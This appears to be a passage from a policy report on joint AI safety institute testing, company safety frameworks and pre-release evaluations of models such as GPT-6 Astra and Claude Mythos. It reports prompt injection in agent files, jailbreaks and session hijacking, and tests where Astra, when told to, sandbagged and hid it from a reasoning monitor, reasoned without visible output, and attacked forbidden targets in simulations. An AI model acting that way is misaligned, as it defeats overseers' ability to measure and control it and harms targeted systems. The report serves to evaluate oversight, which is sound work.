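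Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on different computing set-ups. A third AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes who knew the languages checked them. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but did not say which model got which score. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

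The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Acceptability rates in languages other than English were within about 10 to 15% of the English rates, so a laboratory that relied on the judge alone could mistake the judge's errors for a difference in safety between languages.

The judge was most often wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

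Local law also affected what counted as a safe answer. Canadian reviewers noted that the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem was no longer a valid test of illegal use there. A standard that specified the exact wording and scoring of such a test could still produce the wrong result in some countries.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, in which Britain ran two sets of tasks on Mistral Large, ten times each. Japan and South Korea translated tasks into their languages. This time the institutes agreed on prompts before they began. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this made the results quicker to review than in the first exercise.

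### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise covered AI agents, which plan their work and use tools. The network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

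In Singapore's strand, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a user made a harmless request, such as asking the agent to read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are well below those for chatbots in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and the scoring mixed safety with competence. An agent failed if it stole the money, but it could also fail if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools.

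An agent could also look safer because it was less capable. One agent leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents got better at the language. A regulator who saw only the pass rate might instead conclude that the agent was safer in Farsi.

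Automated judges did worse at evaluating agents than they had at evaluating chatbots. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

For the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results:

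- **Choice of benchmark.** This mattered most. In one set of runs, the models solved about 68% and 57% of the tasks in the easier benchmark, but only about 11% and 8% in the harder one.
- **Randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39%, while the other was much less sensitive.
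- **Length limit.** Doubling the amount of text that one model could process on each task produced almost no extra successes.
- **Instructions and tools.** Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.
- **Repeated attempts.** About half of the tasks in the easier benchmark had mixed results over ten attempts, so a single attempt could easily mislead. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

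Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models' lack of ability. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models could sometimes work around these faults, so it is unclear how much the faults lowered their scores. Seah and colleagues also mistakenly name two different models as the one sensitive to temperature, Model E in their detailed analysis and Model F in their list of key findings.

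### What a testing standard would have to settle

A rule that developers must test their models is of little use until two laboratories can get the same result from the same model. Otherwise a developer could choose the laboratory or settings that gave the better result, and a regulator could not tell whether a new model was safer or the testers had changed their method. The joint tests show that a standard would have to cover details that legislators rarely consider, such as answer length, temperature, the number of attempts and the software that marks the answers.

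Identical settings would not be enough, because the cybersecurity tests suggest that a temperature that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. Testers looking for dangerous abilities need to know what a model can do for a determined user, who will try more than one setting. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest quick trials on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model. A standard could let the final settings differ but specify how much effort testers must make to bring out a model's abilities and require them to record what they tried.

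The network took a step in this direction in July 2026 by completing its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, ways to bring out a model's abilities, record-keeping and common errors, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It complements guidelines from NIST. No recognised body has adopted the network's guidance as a technical standard, but such a body could draw on it.

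Secrecy is a harder problem, because a second laboratory needs the questions and methods to repeat a test, but publishing questions about weapons could help attackers and let developers train their models on those questions. Canada's institute has argued for being open about aims and methods while withholding the most sensitive material. NIST has begun to offer another solution, in which it runs models on hidden questions and scores them all the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

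Even perfect agreement between laboratories would not prove that a test measures the right thing. Three laboratories could agree that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English, and all miss that it answers the same requests in Telugu.

The joint exercises also did not test for either of the two severe dangers the Seoul ministers had named, which were help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The models they named were already public, and the exercises were not checks on models awaiting release, so they cannot show how a developer's strongest unreleased model behaves. The network warned readers not to treat the language results as evidence that a model was fit for release.

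### Whether the network will last

The testing work is arguably the summits' most durable result. Governments let the plan for shared risk thresholds lapse within a year, but the institutes completed three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and were still producing guidance in 2026. The institutes have their own staff and can continue between summits, regardless of the next host's agenda. They have also published translated questions and testing software that others can use even if the network breaks up.

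The political support for it is less secure. A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024) questioned in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether the early cooperation would survive doubts about the American institute's future and Britain's apparent retreat from making developers submit models for testing. The United States was not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the testers used American code. It was still a member in July 2026.

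The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described it as part of a wider trend of dropping the word. The new name suits the institutes' existing work, since all three exercises were mainly about methods. But the original mission also included suggesting ways to reduce risks, and the new name gives members less reason to return to that work.

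Funding is another weakness, because each institute depends on its own government. Canada has promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four. A new government in either country could let the funding lapse without formally leaving the network.

The American body matters most because most leading developers are based in the United States. It has changed its name twice since the network began and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still does technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with Scale AI, that tests how models handle requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. But in 2025 the US Commerce Department also gave the body the job of protecting American companies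 from burdensome foreign regulation. It could therefore help other countries agree on how to measure a model's dangers while opposing rules based on those measurements.

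## How company safety frameworks score against the Seoul commitments

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and nine of them had none when the summit met. This is the best evidence that the summit changed what companies did, although the prospect of regulation may also have contributed. The frameworks are weak. When researchers graded them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the best scored 34%. Since early 2025, four leading developers have loosened their promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous.

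### Who published a framework

The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced its grades for the sixteen original signatories. Six had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Of the other ten, six received an F, which suggests that the remaining four had partly complied. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

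The watchdog applied a stricter test than whether a company had published a document. It placed Meta and xAI among the ten, but both appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's policy was still a draft. That list, from sometime between February and August 2025, shows that eleven of the twenty signatories had published a policy. NVIDIA became the twelfth before the end of the year.

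| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

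The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest check, covering seven of the signatories with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework. It may therefore have one that the public cannot read, but that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish it.

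None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) has published a framework. They do face rules in China, where providers of public-facing generative AI must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also promised in December 2024 to test their models before and after release. But these measures mainly concern content and security, and do not require a company to announce in advance when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

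Chinese companies also have a domestic template. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and counted how many included each of nine common elements.

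| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

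The last row matters because a company that tests a model half-heartedly may never find that it has crossed a threshold. In the safety institutes' first joint exercise, better instructions helped raise one model's reading score by more than nine points.

Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds in other ways, so this does not automatically break them. NVIDIA, for example, gives each model a risk score from one to five, and Bengio and colleagues report that a model that scores five needs approval from an independent committee. Cohere's framework is harder to reconcile with the commitments' focus on severe risks, because it concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

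METR recorded whether each element was present, not how firmly the company committed to it, so "we will stop" and "we may consider stopping" can both count as a condition for halting.

### The SaferAI study

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has graded how firm and detailed the promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions:

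- **Risk identification:** how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** its security, its safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and its checks on whether they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

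Each framework scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher marked the first three dimensions, a second marked governance, and two more reviewed all 780 marks. The team published its reasons and the passages supporting them, so readers can check the marks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
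|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
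| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all companies combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

G42, an Emirati company, came third overall and second on governance. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses.

To get the bottom row, the researchers took the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion and combined those marks using the usual weights. The following example uses invented numbers for three companies and three equally weighted criteria:

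| Criterion (invented marks) | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior risk officer | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Stated limit on risk | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Outside audit | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 15% | 55% |

No company in the example scores above 30%, but a company that copied the best practice in each row would score 55%. Similarly, a real company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting only promises its competitors have already made.

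That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because taking the highest of twelve marks favors any that were too generous. Also, 16 of the 65 top marks went only to companies outside the five that the researchers considered closest to the frontier. Those companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The gap between the median and the combined score was widest in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could create the same roles now. In risk analysis, even the combined score was only 39%, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

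### Where the promises are vaguest

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A full statement of tolerance would give both the severity of a harm and its probability. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither states an acceptable probability, so a company that accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster could publish the same threshold as one that accepts only a one-in-a-million chance.

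No company set a numerical target for its safeguards either, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them would succeed.

Companies did even worse on finding unknown risks. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model with a new kind of dangerous ability could pass every test they require. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

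Wording that leaves companies discretion weakens many of the most important promises. The highest score for policies on halting work was only 50%, which Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each received. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that offered dangerous help already available elsewhere might not reach it. Careful readers can also interpret such language differently, and METR did not count xAI's framework as having conditions for halting development at all.

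Few frameworks give anyone the power to overrule management. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and seven companies said nothing about internal audits. OpenAI and Naver stood out for giving their boards a clear role in overseeing risk. All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and outside evaluation does little to protect the public if the company can suppress a bad result.

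### Whether aviation and nuclear power are a fair comparison

The SaferAI scores measure company frameworks against what Stelling and colleagues call an "aspirational benchmark", not against the Seoul commitments. Cohere could therefore score 8% and still have kept its promise to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in established industries to AI. Siméon Campos, who led that proposal, also co-wrote the study.

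The comparison is harsh in one respect, because it is unreasonable to expect an AI company to give a precise probability of catastrophe when it can't calculate one reliably without the long failure records that aviation has.

But inexperience does not excuse every shortcoming, since a company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer, hire an auditor or state who can stop a release. AI developers should arguably also be held to a stricter standard than the early airlines, which improved by learning from accidents. Developers cannot rely on learning that way if the first serious accident with an AI model could be a pandemic. The older industries are therefore a fair comparison for governance, but less so for numerical risk estimates. It is better to judge those estimates against what competitors already promise, and by that measure the median company still offers only a third of what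 it could.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. They graded whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold set at a dangerously lax level. Marks also involve judgement, and rankings depend on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments, but reviews that also consider research and published test results rank Google DeepMind higher.

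The most important limitation is that the researchers graded documents, so the scores cannot show what the companies do. A careless company with a well-written policy would score better than a careful one that publishes little. The scores are still good evidence of what companies have promised, which helps outsiders spot broken promises.

### Two broader scorecards

The Future of Life Institute tries to cover companies' conduct as well as their promises in its index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. On a scale where a B is worth 3 points and a C is worth 2, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

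Grades for the frameworks alone ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's reviewers and SaferAI criticised many of the same weaknesses, such as thresholds without numbers and too little independent oversight. The two assessments were not fully independent, because the institute's reviewers set their own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index.

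The institute also listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress two years after Seoul. These entries are weak evidence because the institute relied on public information and companies' survey answers and could not verify individual claims.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release model weights openly. It argued that customers can add their own safeguards to such models and that independent experts can examine them. Releasing weights openly may justify grading Mistral's safeguards differently, but it did not prevent the company from publishing the framework it had promised.

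For comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had made an earlier set of eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The paper turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

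The average score on the White House commitments was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A yes-or-no question about a company's own promise is much easier to satisfy than a graded comparison with nuclear power, so these scores don't show that companies kept their White House promises better than their Seoul ones.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had kept its security arrangements secret, which is sometimes sensible. Only one of the eight commitments had required companies to report publicly. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested a public progress report after six months. The Seoul commitments partly solved the reporting problem by requiring a public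 document by a fixed date.

### Retreat from the promise to pause

Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, and some have used revisions to weaken their promises. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry without committing to follow them alone, and whether it will consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board".

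Other leading developers have moved in the same direction:

- **OpenAI** replaced its first framework in 2025 with one that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour. It still promised to halt development at its highest threshold if its safeguards were inadequate.
- **Google DeepMind** allowed itself in 2025 to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. It also replaced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which had given doubling the pace as an example, with the phrase "substantially accelerating". The institute's reviewers judged that it had in effect cancelled its earlier promises to pause, though METR still counted conditions for halting in the new version.
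- **Meta** had said it would stop developing a model if it could not bring a critical risk under control. The institute's reviewers found that promise weaker in its 2026 framework.

xAI weakened a different set of promises between its draft of February 2025 and its final version that August. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it "may" do so.

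Some revisions also added protections. Anthropic's new version provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models the company uses internally. Meta promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. The frameworks have therefore not simply become weaker, though none of these additions replaces a promise to stop.

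The main reason companies give is competition. Anthropic had already argued in an earlier policy that if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic's own model would be small, so it might lower its requirements. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. These arguments have some force, because if one developer stops and the others continue, the danger may fall only slightly, and the developer that cared most about safety loses influence.

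Any company can cite a rival's missing safeguard as a reason to relax its own, and the rival can then cite that lower standard when it next revises its framework. Safeguards could then decline across the industry without any company deciding that the risk was acceptable. Shared thresholds from governments might have prevented this, but the governments that planned them in Seoul never produced any.

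In Seoul, companies promised to hold back models that are too dangerous, with no exception for competition. They may change their approach in response to developments in the science, and they must explain any change publicly. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's and xAI's weaker wording. Even a well-explained change is hard to reconcile with the commitments if it responds to competitors rather than to new scientific findings.

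In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All three said their support depended on other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

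## Whether the promises held when models were released

Government testers now examine many leading AI models before release, which rarely happened in the first months after the Bletchley summit. Companies still largely decide whether to give testers access, and in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before Britain's institute had seen it. The clearest public test of the Seoul promise on risk thresholds came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra safeguards.

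### Early access for government testers

Six months after Bletchley, Britain's institute was still struggling to get the access that Sunak had announced. *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (Politico, 2024) reported that Google DeepMind had given it some early access, but that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not given it early access to their latest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. The written testing statement never obliged the companies to hand over a model, so they had not broken it.

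Access improved later that year. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. In the autumn the British and American institutes ran their first joint pre-release tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. In most cases the American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards with publicly known tricks, a weakness it shared with other models of the time. Anthropic still released the model, and the institutes had no power to delay it.

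The tests have still exposed faults that companies missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. The testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. They had early access to the product, but they attacked the released version, so the flaws had already reached users.

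Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 led to the best-known dispute over the summit promises. The company called the release experimental. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, and gave more detail at the end of April. In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

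Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested the model. But it confirmed that it had given the institute access only after the March release, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025).

Google probably did not break the wording of its Seoul commitments, which set no date for publishing test results, make outside tests optional and leave "deploy" undefined. It could therefore reasonably treat an experimental release as something less than deployment, although the distinction made little difference to people already using the model. But Google did not do what Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

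By 2026 the American centre had testing agreements with five developers. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A company that fears similar treatment has a strong reason to offer early access, regardless of what it promised at a summit.

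Nobody outside these arrangements can calculate how often the promise of early testing has held. Britain's institute, AISI, reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many models companies released without government tests, and how much time and access testers had for the rest. The detailed terms of access are largely private, and the public mostly learns about cases that a company or an institute chooses to describe, or that journalists uncover.

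### The threshold that GPT-6 Astra crossed

OpenAI has described the Astra case in unusual detail, so outsiders can follow it from the first warning to the release. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.
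2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and promised to let government agencies test the model.

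OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to secure its training systems. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, but the company suspected that the model had memorized some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws.

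Experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra first broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the attack.

OpenAI could have disputed the "Critical" label, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the framework gives no number. It applied the label anyway, which is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously. But a company that interpreted its own threshold in its favor, or tested less thoroughly, would leave no comparable public record.

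The framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had to address the risks that criminals might misuse Astra and that Astra might attack systems without being asked. Internally, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its actions and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. For the public release, it trained Astra to refuse more requests, added automatic monitoring and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

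In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards might stop an attacker whom the model did not refuse. Even so, the failure rate was too high for OpenAI to rely on refusals alone.

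OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after deciding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the public evidence, the company followed its own procedure and kept its Seoul promise to release a model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. That does not show that the risk was acceptable, and no outsider had to agree that it was before the release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed one serious weakness, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

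This matters because a model that hides its abilities could appear to be below a threshold. OpenAI had told Astra to deceive the monitor, so the experiment does not show that Astra would do so unprompted. But the company accepted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it did.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety documents, that it was the company's first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. So far, OpenAI has delayed models that crossed the highest threshold and strengthened their safeguards, but it has not withheld any from the market.

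### What Britain's institute found

Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI found that the model could solve much harder maths problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning, an ability that could help a model evade monitors. AISI did not have time to finish testing how easy Astra was to monitor when it worked as an agent, and OpenAI released the model with those tests incomplete. The Bletchley statement set no minimum time for testing.

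In another set of tests before the release, the institute got a less reassuring result than OpenAI had. OpenAI had given the models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left them a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in AISI's tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

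Both sets of tests were artificial. AISI had another AI model simulate the scenarios and turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. OpenAI also ran its tests without its normal safeguards. They used different scenarios, so both results could be correct. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures on launch day would have had too favourable a picture. AISI published its own figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

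The strongest outside support for the "Critical" rating came on 1 December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential without hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

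These results closely match the second condition in OpenAI's threshold, because both models worked out new techniques when given a general goal. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways the test was easier than a real attack: the network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start.

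Zero Energy also could not show whether OpenAI had been right to release either model. That depended on the safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had turned the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks and GPT-6 Astra for almost three months.

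Even good safeguards on Astra may protect the public only for a while. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to have hacking abilities similar to Astra's during 2027. Users could remove any safeguards from those models, so the main benefit of OpenAI's precautions may be the time they give organisations to repair their systems.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

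Anthropic delayed a model much longer than OpenAI did. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that an immediate public release would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser.

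Government tests supported the concern. AISI had built a 32-step simulated attack that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The summit commitments are a weak explanation for the delay. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same month it first had these models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the revised framework a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The company was therefore more cautious with Mythos than its critics thought its framework required.

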